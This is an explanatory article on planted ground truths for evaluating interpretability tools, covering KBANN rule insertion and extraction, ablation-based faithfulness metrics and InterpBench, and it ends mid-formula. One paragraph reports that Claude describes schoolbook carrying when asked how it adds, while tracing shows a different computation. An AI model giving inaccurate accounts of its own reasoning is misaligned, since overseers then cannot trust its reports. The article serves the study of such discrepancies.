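# Planted ground truth in interpretability, from KBANN rule insertion to compiled transformers

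## What is a planted ground truth, and why do interpretability tools need one?

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Training adjusts thousands or billions of numbers in a network until its outputs fit a set of examples, but nobody writes down the procedure the network ends up using. Researchers therefore build tools that describe a trained network, for instance with a list of if-then rules or a map of the parts that matter for a given behaviour. A planted ground truth is a mechanism that experimenters put into a network so that they can check a tool's description against it. Methods for writing a mechanism into a network range from KBANN, a system that wrote if-then rules into small networks around 1990, to Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

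### The missing answer key

In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) argue that a procedure for checking explanations can't be trusted until it has been shown to separate true explanations from false ones, and that the true explanation is unknown for the networks of real interest. Two years later, in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) still know of no established way to obtain unique or provably correct explanations of this kind for real-world transformers.

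Without a known ground truth, checking that an explanation reproduces what the network does is not enough, because different procedures can give the same answers. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two small transformers on the same task, addition modulo 59 (clock arithmetic with 59 hours). Both networks place the numbers on a circle. One then adds the two angles, a "clock" procedure that Nanda and colleagues had already found in a similar network. The other averages the two points and works out which pair of opposite "pizza slices" the midpoint falls in. An investigator who knew the clock procedure and checked only the sums could easily have concluded that both networks used it.

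Zhong and colleagues told the two apart by examining logits, the scores a network assigns to every possible answer, the highest of which determines its output. When they reduced the second network to a single circle, the clock formula accounted for about 75 per cent of the variance in its logits and the pizza formula for about 99 per cent. Without a rival formula for comparison, a researcher might well have considered 75 per cent a success.

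A language model's fluent explanation of its own computation can also be wrong. In an example from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude gives 95 as the sum of 36 and 59 and, when asked how, describes the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Anthropic's researchers traced the computation and found two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other fixing its last digit. The schoolbook method gives the same answer, but it is a different calculation from the one they traced. Anthropic warns, however, that some of the mechanisms its tools reveal may be artefacts of the tools, and there is no independent record of how Claude adds to check the tracing against.

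Explanations worked out by hand can serve as a partial answer key, but they take a lot of work, and *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) points out that they can be incomplete or wrong even after careful analysis. To plant a mechanism, researchers start with the explanation and then build the network from it.

### How a planted-truth test runs

1. Choose a mechanism, such as a set of rules, a program or a wiring diagram.
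2. Build it into a network, either by calculating the network's numbers directly or by training under a constraint that forces the mechanism in.
3. Optionally, train the network further, so that it corrects errors in the mechanism or comes to resemble an ordinary trained network.
4. Hide the mechanism from the tool, which receives only the network and whatever inputs it normally needs.
5. Run the tool.
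6. Compare its account with the mechanism.

The optional training can make the planted ground truth inaccurate. Lindner and colleagues used training to compress a compiled sorting network into fewer dimensions. The compressed network still sorted almost perfectly, but it appeared to store a token's target position as a single number, whereas the original used a separate dimension for each possible position. Anyone who still evaluated interpretability tools against the original program would have been using a slightly wrong ground truth.

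When the tool itself learns from examples, the mechanisms used to test it must be kept out of its training. Tan and colleagues train a predictor on networks whose planted mechanisms it can see, then score it on 16 held-out cases. Comparing a tool's answer with the planted mechanism is reliable only if that mechanism is the one correct description of the network, which it may not be. The mechanism can also be something other than a wiring diagram. *Pando*, a test from 2026, uses a known decision tree.

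### A network small enough to check by hand

A neural network consists of units, each holding a number, its activation. Every connection between units has a weight. A unit multiplies each incoming activation by the weight on its connection, adds up the products and sets the total against a number of its own, the bias. In the networks of Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, the paper that describes KBANN, the result then passes through the sigmoid, or logistic, function:

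activation = 1 / (1 + e^−(total − bias))

The activation is close to 1 when the total is well above the bias, close to 0 when it is well below, and exactly 0.5 when the two are equal. Towell and Shavlik subtract the bias, while many later texts add it, which only changes its sign. A unit with a high bias becomes active only when all its inputs are active, so it behaves like a logical "and". With a low bias, any single active input is enough, so the unit behaves like "or". Towell and Shavlik acknowledge that McCulloch and Pitts, and Kleene, had already described how to write logic into units with a simple threshold, and they claim the idea of training networks built this way as their own contribution.

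Suppose a committee has three members, A, B and C, and passes a motion when at least two of them vote for it. An experimenter tries to plant this procedure in a network but forgets the pair B and C. The planted rules are "pass if A and B are in favour" and "pass if A and C are in favour". Hidden unit H1 detects the first pair, H2 detects the second, and an output unit becomes active if either of them does. All weights are 4, the hidden units have a bias of 6 and the output unit has a bias of 2, following the settings in KBANN. An output above 0.5 counts as "pass".

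There are eight possible ballots, and the network gets seven right. When B and C vote in favour and A votes against, neither hidden unit detects its pair, the output is 0.26, and the motion wrongly fails. Three tools examine the network and return three explanations:

| Explanation | Agrees with the network's outputs | Agrees with the correct answers | Matches the planted mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
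| The motion passes when at least two members are in favour | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | No |
| One unit detects "B or C"; the output requires that unit and A | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 | No |
| One unit detects "A and B", another "A and C"; either is enough | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 | Yes |

The first explanation describes the voting rule perfectly but gets the network wrong. The second predicts every output, including the mistake, yet no unit in the network detects "B or C". It implies that the votes of B and C affect the result only through a single unit, so forcing that unit to zero would defeat even a unanimous motion. In the real network, forcing H1 to zero on a unanimous ballot lowers the output only from 0.99 to 0.82, because H2 is still active. This one intervention reveals a difference between the explanation and the network that comparing their outputs on all eight ballots could not.

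Writers on explanation use different terms for these distinctions. Researchers who extract rules from networks call agreement with the network's outputs "fidelity". Camburu, whose definition *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes, warns against confusing an accurate description of how a model makes decisions with a correct argument for solving the task, which is the first tool's error. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) also separates the features that determine the right label from those that influence the model's prediction, even when the model relies on a spurious correlation. It argues that fidelity is not a sufficient test, because explanations with similar fidelity scores can contradict one another.

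### Transformers and circuits

The same three comparisons apply to transformers, but the parts are larger. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it keeps a vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds its result to it, so later layers can read anything that earlier layers added.

Attention heads and MLP layers read from and write to the residual stream. An attention head moves information between positions. If x is the table of all the position vectors, the head first computes softmax(x W_QK xᵀ), a grid of weights that sets how much each position takes from every other. The softmax makes the weights in each row positive and makes them sum to 1. The head then uses this grid to mix the vectors x W_OV and adds the mixture to the residual stream. The network learns the matrices W_QK and W_OV, or a compiler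 calculates them. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. Its units are much like those of the committee network, but they usually use a simpler function than the sigmoid.

Researchers represent a transformer as a computation graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, and an edge runs from each component to every later one that can read its output. A circuit is the part of the graph that carries out a particular behaviour, and circuit discovery is the automatic search for circuits. The most studied example is the circuit for indirect object identification in the language model GPT-2, which Wang and colleagues worked out by hand in 2023. In this task, the model should continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary".

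### Ablation and faithfulness

Most of these searches, and most of the checks on their results, rely on ablation. The researcher replaces a component's activation with another value, runs the rest of the network, and sees what changes. The new value is commonly zero (zero ablation), the component's average activation over a set of inputs (mean ablation), or its activation on a different input, such as the same sentence with other names (resample ablation). The researcher can replace a node's output along all of its outgoing edges or along only one.

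The choice of ablation method matters because zero is an arbitrary value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that nothing makes it a neutral state for a component. Mean and resample ablation keep the activations closer to their usual range. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024), these methods remove the information that varies across the chosen inputs and preserve whatever is constant, so a test about names can leave general grammar intact.

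Different ablation methods can give very different results on the committee network. When A and B vote in favour and C votes against, H1 is active and the output is 0.88. Zero ablation of H1 lowers the output to 0.18, and mean ablation, using H1's average over all eight ballots, lowers it to 0.40. Resample ablation with the value from a unanimous ballot leaves the output at 0.88, because H1 is just as active on that ballot. A researcher who tried only that replacement would conclude that H1 plays no part in the decision.

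To judge a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour survives. This is the circuit's faithfulness. One common version, which *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses with mean ablation, puts the result on a scale:

faithfulness = (score of the circuit − score with everything ablated) / (score of the full model − score with everything ablated)

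The score might be the average gap between the logits of "Mary" and "John". A circuit that recovers the whole gap gets 1, and one that does no better than the fully ablated model gets 0.

A circuit's faithfulness score measures less than its name suggests. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects a model's actual reasoning. They want researchers to evaluate it separately from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Circuit researchers use the word more narrowly, to mean how well a behaviour survives ablation, which they can measure. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. They concluded that the scores reflect the researchers' choices as well as the circuit. Changing the ablation can even reverse the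 ranking of discovery methods. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) therefore report several checks instead of a single score in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, 2026) tested whether the more faithful of two circuits is at least the better one. They took reference circuits for fourteen tasks, made altered versions of the same size by swapping some components for others, and scored every version for faithfulness. On separate prompts, they then measured how often each version gave the same answer as the intact model, including its mistakes. For one task, which asks for a year later than a given one, they counted correct answers instead. On every task, there were pairs of altered circuits in which the more faithful circuit did worse on the separate prompts. This happened even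 when both measurements used resample ablation, though mostly at modest rates, from 0.7 to 16.3 per cent of pairs.

Zero ablation did far worse. Ten of the tasks came from InterpBench, a collection of transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained to contain circuits chosen in advance, so for these tasks the planted circuit could be compared with altered versions of it. In 71.7 per cent of these comparisons on one task, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score under zero ablation reproduced the model's answers less well, trailing by 61 percentage points on average. Part of that gap arises because Geng and colleagues measured the answers under resample ablation, and a circuit can perform better under one kind of ablation than another. But a researcher with only an ordinary trained model and a faithfulness score would have had no reason to suspect the higher-scoring circuit, because there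 would have been no planted circuit to compare it with.

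## How did KBANN write rules into a network and read them out?

Towell, Shavlik and Noordewier (1990) introduced KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks), a method for correcting rules, in *Refinement of Approximate Domain Theories by Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*. A domain theory is a set of if-then rules about a task, and an approximate one is only partly right. KBANN inserted the rules into a neural network, trained the network on labelled examples to correct them, and then extracted the revised set. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, call extraction possibly the most difficult of the three stages.

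The original rules could be very inaccurate. One task in Towell and Shavlik's 1994 paper was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA that come just before genes. Noordewier took the rules from the biological literature, and before training they rejected all 106 example sequences, 53 of which were promoters. The rules still contained information about where in the sequence to look. A network that started from them needed about 15 training examples to come within five percentage points of the error rate it reached with 80, while an ordinary network needed more than 50. The wiring alone does not explain this advantage, because when Towell and Shavlik kept the wiring but replaced the inserted weights with random ones, the network took longer to train and did worse on new examples.

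KBANN had most of what a planted-truth test needs, although it was not designed to test interpretability tools. Training the network between inserting and extracting the rules complicates such a test, because the training is meant to change the mechanism.

### From rules to wiring

KBANN accepts rules about statements that are simply true or false, and no rule may depend on its own conclusion. The conditions within a rule must all hold. To express "or", the user writes several rules with the same conclusion. Towell and Shavlik illustrate the translation with five rules:

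- A if B and Z
- B if C and D
- B if E, F and G
- Z if Y and not X
- Y if S and T

KBANN turns them into a network in seven steps:

1. Rewrite alternative rules. B has two rules with more than one condition each, so KBANN creates two new terms, B′ for "C and D" and B″ for "E, F and G". Either one is enough for B.
2. Map the rules onto a network. The basic facts (C, D, E, F, G, S, T and X) become input units, the final conclusion A becomes the output unit, and every conclusion in between becomes a hidden unit. Each condition becomes a weighted connection.
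3. Number each unit by the length of its longest path to an input. B′, B″ and Y are at level 1, B and Z are at level 2, and A is at level 3.
4. Add extra hidden units, if the user asks for them, at levels the user specifies.
5. Add input units for features that the rules leave out but an expert considers relevant.
6. Add connections with a weight of zero wherever a unit at one level does not yet feed a unit at the next.
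7. Add a small random number to every weight and bias. These numbers are too small to affect the output, but they stop identical units from receiving identical corrections and remaining copies of one another.

The rewriting in step 1 prevents false conclusions by giving each rule its own unit. Suppose instead that Y follows either from conditions 1, 2 and 3 or from conditions 4, 5, 6 and 7, and that all seven feed Y directly with equal weights. Any bias low enough for conditions 1, 2 and 3 to activate Y would also let combinations such as 1, 3, 4 and 7 activate it, though they satisfy neither rule. Unequal weights would not help. The weights in each rule must add up to more than the bias, so the two largest in the first rule total more than two-thirds of the bias, and the three largest in the second total more than three-quarters. Those five conditions together would activate Y without satisfying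 either rule.

KBANN adds zero-weight connections because an incomplete theory may omit a feature that matters, and training can adjust only connections that exist. In the committee network, whose planted rules omit the pair B and C, KBANN would add a zero-weight connection from C to H1, the unit that detects "A and B". If training raised that weight to 4, H1 would become active whenever any two members were in favour, and the network would get all eight ballots right.

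Users can also protect rules from training. KBANN gives the unit for a protected rule no extra connections and freezes its weights. Towell and Shavlik did this in a second DNA task for the rules that defined the letter Y as shorthand for "C or T", so that part of the network is still known after training.

### Setting the weights

KBANN gives each positive condition a weight of w and each negated condition a weight of −w. If a rule has P positive conditions and all its conditions must hold, the bias is:

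bias = (P − ½)w

A unit that needs only one of several alternatives has a bias of w/2. Towell and Shavlik usually set w to 4, which they found worked well.

The rule "A if B, C, D and not E" has three positive conditions, so the bias is 2.5 × 4 = 10. When B, C and D are true and E is false, the total input is 12. That is 2 above the bias, and the sigmoid function turns this difference into an activation of 0.88. If B is instead false, or E is true and subtracts 4, the total falls to 8. That is 2 below the bias, and the activation is 0.12. Negated conditions do not count towards P because they contribute nothing when they are satisfied.

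KBANN also accepts M-of-N rules, which hold when at least M of N listed conditions are true. If no condition is negated, the bias for such a rule is (M − ½)w. The committee's real voting rule, at least two of three, therefore needs only one unit, with three weights of 4 and a bias of 6.

### Rules that depend on other rules

The activations of 0.88 and 0.12 assume that every condition is exactly 0 or 1. That is true of a yes-or-no input, but many conditions are themselves hidden units, with activations of only 0.88 or 0.12. In arguing that the translation is correct, Towell and Shavlik treat these values as approximately 1 and 0, and they leave the full proofs to Towell (1991), in *Symbolic Knowledge and Neural Networks*. Applying their settings a second time, a calculation that is not in their paper, gives a much less decisive answer:

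| Conditions of "A if B, C, D and not E" | Activation of A when the conditions are inputs | Activation of A when the conditions are hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| All four met | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| One not met | 0.12 | 0.05 |

When all four conditions are met, the total from the hidden units is 4 × (3 × 0.88 − 0.12), or about 10.09 using unrounded activations, barely above the bias of 10. The rule still works if an activation above 0.5 counts as "true". With five such conditions it would fail, because A would reach only 0.41 even when all five were met.

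Errors also build up over several levels. Suppose each rule in a chain has two conditions, and all of them are met. The activation is 0.88 at the first level, 0.74 at the second and 0.48 at the third, so the third unit falls below 0.5 even though the rules support its conclusion. A larger w greatly reduces the problem. With w = 8, the activation of 0.52 in the table becomes 0.97.

KBANN could tolerate errors like these because training could correct them. They are more serious for a planted ground truth, because the rules would describe the network incorrectly even before training. Experimenters can catch the discrepancy by comparing the network's outputs with those of the rules before running the interpretability tool.

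### Training a network that starts out confident

Towell and Shavlik trained their networks with backpropagation, the standard method, which traces the error at the output back through the network to work out how to change each weight. An ordinary network starts with small random weights and has no firm answers. A KBANN network starts with outputs near 0 or 1, whether or not they are correct, and this makes mistakes hard to fix. The usual error measure is half the squared difference between the desired output d and the actual activation a, summed over the output units. The resulting correction to an output unit's total input is proportional to:

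(d − a) × a(1 − a)

The factor a(1 − a) is close to zero when a is near 0 or 1, so a wrong answer near either extreme produces almost no correction. Rumelhart and colleagues had considered this an advantage in ordinary networks because it makes them resistant to noise, but in a network built from approximate rules, it makes the rules' errors hard to correct.

Towell and Shavlik's remedy was cross-entropy, an error measure suggested by Hinton:

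error = −Σ [(1 − d) log₂(1 − a) + d log₂ a]

With cross-entropy, the correction is proportional to d − a alone. Suppose an output should be 1, but two conditions in its rule are unmet and its activation is 0.0025. Ignoring a constant factor from the logarithm, the correction is about 0.0025 under squared error and about 1 under cross-entropy, roughly 400 times as large. Towell and Shavlik found that cross-entropy shortened training and improved performance on new examples.

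The change helps output units most. Backpropagation still multiplies the correction by a(1 − a) at every hidden unit it passes through, so an example that leaves a hidden unit far below its bias hardly changes that unit. This may help planted rules survive training, but it also makes wrong rules harder to repair.

Towell and Shavlik also describe an optional penalty for moving weights away from their inserted values, which they add to the error during training:

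penalty = λ Σ (wᵢ − wᵢ,₀)² / (1 + (wᵢ − wᵢ,₀)²)

Here wᵢ is a weight's current value, wᵢ,₀ is its value at insertion, and λ sets the balance between fitting the examples and staying close to the original rules. A small change adds about λ times its square to the penalty, but no single change can add as much as λ. Moving one weight by 4 adds 0.94λ, while moving four weights by 1 each adds 2λ in total. A simple squared penalty would reverse the order, adding 16λ for the single large change and 4λ for the four smaller ones. Towell and Shavlik's formula therefore favours one large edit over several moderate ones, which should make the result easier to read as a changed rule. They say that the penalty makes trained networks easier to interpret, but they did not use it in any of the 1994 paper's experiments. InterpBench's transformers also depend on a training penalty, but theirs constrains what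 components do rather than the values of individual weights.

Researchers often train networks with weight decay, which repeatedly pulls every weight slightly towards zero. In *A Framework for Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning*, Shavlik (1992) argues that weights in a network with inserted rules should instead decay towards their initial values, to preserve the original knowledge. However, Towell and Shavlik used decay towards zero in their 1993 extraction experiments, multiplying each weight by 0.99999 after every example. Over 10,000 examples, that decay alone would reduce a planted weight of 4 to about 3.6.

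Training corrected some kinds of mistake better than others. Towell and Shavlik deliberately damaged the promoter rules and found that KBANN still outperformed an ordinary network after they added one irrelevant condition for every two original ones. It lost its advantage when they reversed the meaning of 30 per cent of the conditions, or deleted much more than 10 per cent of the rules. Shavlik concludes that KBANN is better at discarding false information than at discovering what is missing. Training can reduce the weight on an irrelevant condition, but to replace a missing rule it has to build a new combination of features, often without a spare unit to represent it.

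### Reading the rules back out

After training, the network contains a revised version of the rules, but only in its weights and biases. Towell and Shavlik extract these rules one unit at a time, by working out which combinations of inputs make the unit's total exceed its bias. They compare two methods for doing this, SUBSET and MofN.

SUBSET searches for sets of connections whose combined weight exceeds the bias. It is Towell and Shavlik's version of an approach that Saito and Nakano, and later Fu, had already published. If training lowers the bias in "A if B, C, D and not E" from 10 to 6 and leaves the weights unchanged, any three of the four conditions are enough, so SUBSET returns four rules, one for each group of three.

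The number of possible sets doubles with each added connection. A unit with 20 connections has more than a million, and the promoter network has 228 input units. Towell and Shavlik therefore limited how many sets SUBSET could return for each unit, but they still got about 300 rules for each of their two DNA tasks.

They also noticed that a single M-of-N rule could replace many of SUBSET's rules. In the example, "A if at least three of the four conditions B, C, D and not-E hold" is equivalent to all four of SUBSET's rules. They designed MofN to look for such rules. It groups connections with similar weights, sets each weight to its group's average, and removes groups that do not affect whether the unit is active. It then retrains the biases with the weights frozen and writes a rule for each unit.

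Shavlik gives the example of a unit Z with a bias of 11 and seven inputs. Inputs A, C and F have weights averaging 6.1, and the other four have weights averaging 1.1. If only one of A, C and F is active, the total is at most 6.1 + 4 × 1.1 = 10.5, which is below the bias. If two are active, the total is at least 12.2, which is above it. The four small weights never change the result, so MofN drops them and returns "Z if at least two of A, C and F".

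When several groups of different weights matter, MofN rewrites the weighted sum as separate rules if five or fewer are enough. Otherwise it leaves the weights in the rule, and a biologist reading it has to add them up to see when the rule applies.

MofN also depends on how KBANN plants rules. Apart from the small random numbers, every connection in a newly built network has a weight of 4, −4 or 0, and Towell and Shavlik observed that the weights tend to form loose clusters during training. Shavlik says the method works well only on networks built from rules, because it needs weights that fall into a few groups. Success on a KBANN network is therefore weak evidence that MofN could find rules in a network that started from random weights.

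### What the extraction methods assume

SUBSET and MofN both assume that every unit's activation is close to 0 or 1. Each connection then carries either its full weight or nothing, and each unit behaves like a true-or-false rule. The activation of 0.52 in the table above shows that a newly built network can violate this assumption. Towell and Shavlik point out that slightly modifying the sigmoid can make units behave almost like switches. When MofN retrains the biases, it makes the sigmoid at least five times as steep as usual, which raises an activation of 0.88 to above 0.9999. But the extracted rules then describe this steeper network, which may give different answers from the original where activations were intermediate.

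Both methods also assume that training does not significantly change what each unit means, so the extracted rules can keep their labels. One hidden unit in the promoter network is labeled "minus-35", for a region about 35 letters before the point where the cell starts copying the gene. If the unit still detects that region after training, the extracted rule can use the same label, and a biologist can compare it directly with the original rule. Without labels, the biologist would first have to work out what each hidden unit represented. The labels also make extraction easier than a blind test, because the methods start with a list of the concepts in the network and need to find only the conditions for each.

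Towell and Shavlik found that the meanings of units were usually quite stable in the trained networks they examined, though they acknowledge that earlier work by Sutton suggests this may not hold in general. In the committee network, a label could become misleading if training repaired the missing rule by raising the weight from C to H1. An accurate extraction method would then find that H1 is active when at least two of A, B and C are in favour, but it would still label the unit "A and B" because that was the planted rule.

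Missing rules make this kind of drift likely. Towell and Shavlik explain that KBANN cannot add units during training, so it can make up for a missing rule only by altering an existing rule to cover both. They warn that this makes the network very hard to interpret and may also damage correct rules. In their paper on extraction, they recommend that the system at least flag rules for review when the meanings of their units have shifted substantially.

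## Did rule extraction recover the known rules?

The rules that KBANN inserted were a starting point for training, so they can't serve as ground truth for the trained network. Mooney and Shavlik, in their review of this research, describe it as revising human-engineered rules to fit data. If training repaired the missing rule in the committee network, an accurate extraction method would have to return rules that differ from the inserted ones.

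Researchers need to know which rules a trained network follows to check an extraction method. Towell and Shavlik did not know this for any of their tasks. On the DNA tasks, they knew only the inserted rules, which were partly wrong. On two artificial tasks, the MONKS problems, they also knew the rules that determined the correct answers, so the MONKS experiment in their 1993 paper is the closest KBANN came to a planted-truth test.

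### The MONKS problems

Thrun and colleagues published the MONKS problems in 1991, along with the results of 25 learning programs. Each example describes a figure with six features: head shape and body shape (round, square or octagonal), whether it smiles, what it holds (a sword, a balloon or a flag), jacket colour (red, yellow, green or blue) and whether it has a tie. There are only 432 possible figures, so an experimenter can test a network or a set of rules on every one.

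In the first problem, a figure is a monk if its head and body have the same shape or its jacket is red. Four short rules express this, one for each shape and one for the jacket.

In the second problem, a figure is a monk if exactly two of six conditions are true: it has a round head, has a round body, is smiling, holds a sword, wears a red jacket, and wears a tie. Writing this as ordinary if-then rules takes 15 rules, one for each possible pair, and each rule needs six conditions because it must also state that the other four are false. In M-of-N form, a single rule can state that at least two of the six conditions are true but not at least three.

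The second problem was also much harder to learn than the first. Only four of the 25 programs classified all 432 figures correctly, compared with nine of 23 on the first problem. The average score was 76.3 per cent, compared with 88.8 per cent on the first. A program that always answered "no" would have scored 67 per cent on the second problem, since 290 of the figures are not monks.

### Damaging the rules and trying to get them back

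Towell and Shavlik wanted to know how hard it was to recover the correct theory from a slightly wrong one. They made five damaged versions of the first theory and 15 of the second. In some versions they deleted conditions, added irrelevant ones or replaced a necessary condition with an irrelevant one. They also reversed the meaning of conditions in the first theory and changed the required number in the second, for example from "exactly two" to "exactly three" or "three or more". The damage affected every rule in a theory, so adding one condition throughout the first theory could turn "red jacket" into "red jacket and smiling" and also lengthen the three rules about shape.

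For each damaged theory, they followed the same procedure:

1. Build a KBANN network from the damaged rules.
2. Train a copy of it on a small share of the 432 figures until it classifies all of those correctly.
3. Extract one set of rules with MofN and another with SUBSET.
4. Test the network and both sets of rules on all 432 figures.
5. If any of the three makes a mistake, start again with a fresh copy and a slightly larger training set that includes the previous one. Stop when all three are perfect or when the training set contains every figure.

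They repeated this 25 times for each damaged theory and recorded how many training examples the network and each set of rules needed to reach a perfect score, meaning the correct answer for all 432 figures. Rules could reach that score without having the same form as the correct theory or agreeing with the network they came from.

Towell and Shavlik judged whether MofN had found the correct theory by the average number of conditions in the rule sets that scored perfectly. A rule set that classifies every figure correctly and has no more conditions than the correct theory is probably that theory, although an average over 25 runs could hide a few exceptions.

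By this standard, MofN did well. On the first problem, it returned the original rules for four of the five damaged versions and added several useless conditions for the fifth. On the second problem, seven of the 15 versions left the network unable to learn even its training examples. On the other eight, MofN extracted the correct rules whenever it learned the problem.

SUBSET was less reliable. It sometimes needed fewer examples than the network, and once fewer than MofN, but on one damaged version of the first problem it never produced a perfect set of rules. The network had reliably learned that problem from half of the figures, so the extraction method was at fault. An experimenter could have found this failure without knowing the correct theory, by comparing the rules' answers with the network's.

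### Correct rules from an incorrect network

In 12 of the 13 cases with usable results, MofN's rules needed fewer training examples than the network to classify all 432 figures correctly. Towell and Shavlik traced the network's remaining mistakes to connections with small weights, which had picked up accidental patterns in the training examples. MofN removed those connections, so its rules did not repeat the mistakes.

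The extracted rules thus described the correct theory better than they described the network, the same kind of error as in the first explanation in the committee example. Such rules counted as a success in the MONKS experiment. A method whose rules reproduced the network's mistakes would have counted as a failure until the network had seen enough examples to stop making them.

The seven versions that the network could not learn would have made a better test of faithfulness. Some swapped one necessary condition for an irrelevant one, and others required exactly four or five matches. In all seven, the network got stuck in a local minimum, a setting of the weights from which no small change reduces the error. Towell and Shavlik had hoped it would discard the bad rules and learn as an ordinary network does. A network that started from random weights could reliably learn the second problem from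 47 per cent of the figures, so the inserted rules had made learning harder.

These networks did not follow the correct theory, so any method that extracted that theory from them would have been wrong. Towell and Shavlik say this rarely happened, but they left the seven cases out of their charts and did not analyse whether the extracted rules matched the networks' mistaken behaviour.

### DNA tasks without a known answer

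For the two DNA tasks, nobody had a complete and correct set of rules to compare with the extracted ones. One task was to recognise promoters, and the other was to find splice junctions, the boundaries between stretches of DNA that a cell keeps when making a protein and stretches that it removes. In the splice-junction task, the network had to classify the centre of each 60-letter sequence as one of two kinds of boundary or neither. The 21 initial rules for this task came from textbooks and recognised 40 per cent of one kind of boundary but only 3 per cent of the other. Towell and Shavlik used 1,000 examples, chosen at random from 3,190.

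Towell and Shavlik first measured how accurately the extracted rules classified examples that the network had not seen in training. On promoters, MofN's rules were about as accurate as the networks they came from, and significantly more accurate than SUBSET's rules and those of three programs that did not use neural networks. On splice junctions, SUBSET's rules were again much worse, but the accuracies of MofN, the networks and two of the other programs were statistically indistinguishable. One of those two programs, C4.5, builds decision trees from the examples alone, without a network or initial rules. It still matched MofN, so high accuracy alone is not evidence that a method has read a network correctly.

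Towell and Shavlik therefore also measured the rules' fidelity to the network. They used the training examples for this and reported separate figures for cases where the network was right and cases where it was wrong:

| Task and method | Agreement overall | When the network was right | When the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters, MofN | 99% | 98% | 10% |
| Promoters, SUBSET | 87% | 90% | 24% |
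| Splice junctions, MofN | 93% | 95% | 31% |
| Splice junctions, SUBSET | 86% | 87% | 38% |

A method's overall figure should lie between its two separate figures. MofN's overall figure of 99 per cent on promoters does not, so at least one of the published numbers must be slightly wrong.

The overall agreement figures look impressive mainly because the networks made few mistakes on their training examples. MofN's splice-junction results imply a network error rate of only a few per cent. If a network is right on 97 per cent of examples, and someone who has never seen it writes rules that are right on 95 per cent, their mistakes together cover at most 8 per cent of examples. The network and the rules must therefore agree on at least 92 per cent, which is only slightly below MofN's 93 per cent.

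A network's mistakes are more informative, because rules that only solve the task well would not be expected to reproduce them. The promoter task has only two possible answers, so rules that disagreed with a mistaken network were right. MofN's rules corrected about 90 per cent of the network's mistakes and reproduced about 10 per cent. SUBSET's rules shared more of the network's mistakes on both tasks, but they also made more mistakes of their own, so some of the overlap may be coincidence.

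### The missing "conformation" rules

One change to the promoter rules has more evidence behind it. Under the initial theory, a sequence is a promoter if it has the right letters in two regions, called minus-10 and minus-35, and the right "conformation". The conformation rules described patterns of letters, many outside those regions, meant to capture the twist of the DNA helix. When Towell and Shavlik trained a network on all the promoter examples and extracted its rules, both MofN and SUBSET returned a definition that required only the two regions. They concluded that the network had learned to disregard conformation.

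Two comparison programs gave similar results. EITHER, which edits rules without using a network, also dropped the conformation rules, and LINUS, which can use the initial rules as extra features, seldom relied on them. Towell and Shavlik took this as evidence that letters outside the two regions matter less than the biological hypothesis suggested. The agreement is reasonable evidence about the DNA examples because it comes from several different methods, but it is weaker evidence about what the network had stopped using, since neither program examined the network.

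Zero-ablating the conformation unit on new sequences could have tested the claim directly. MofN includes a limited form of this test. It sets the input from each group of connections to zero and removes the group if this doesn't switch the receiving unit on or off for any training example. But MofN does this after averaging the weights, and it uses only training examples, so a group it removes could still affect the original network's answers on new sequences.

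### Why more accurate rules are not more faithful

Towell and Shavlik report in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* that, in early tests on both DNA tasks, MofN's rules classified new examples more accurately than the networks they came from. This made them better rules, but it also means they did not describe the networks exactly. If a network is right on 92 out of 100 examples and the rules extracted from it are right on 95, they must give different answers on at least three.

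Towell and Shavlik suggest that extraction reduces overfitting, which happens when a network learns accidental details of its training examples that do not hold for new ones. When they changed the training procedure to limit overfitting, the networks became more accurate while the rules' accuracy stayed about the same, and the difference between them was no longer statistically significant. The rules also lost less accuracy than the networks on new examples, as one would expect if MofN had discarded some of the accidental details.

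In the 1993 paper, Towell and Shavlik describe rule extraction as an extreme form of pruning, in which researchers delete superfluous parts of a network. Pruning can make a network more accurate on new examples. MofN also retrains the biases after simplifying the network, so its rules describe a network that has been further fitted to the data. Someone who wanted to know why the original network failed on a particular sequence might find that MofN had removed the connections responsible.

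### Automata in recurrent networks

Giles and Omlin used a similar process of insertion, training and extraction with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and feed their activations at each step into the next. They inserted the transitions of a deterministic finite automaton instead of if-then rules. Such an automaton has a fixed number of states, and each symbol moves it from its current state to a particular next state. It accepts the sequence if it ends in an accepting state. For example, an automaton with the states "even" and "odd" can check whether a string contains an even number of 1s. Each 1 moves it to the other state, and each 0 leaves it where it is.

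In Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, each state has its own neuron, and each weight connects a combination of current state and symbol to a neuron at the next step:

activation of neuron i at the next step = σ(bᵢ + Σ Wᵢⱼₖ Sⱼ Iₖ)

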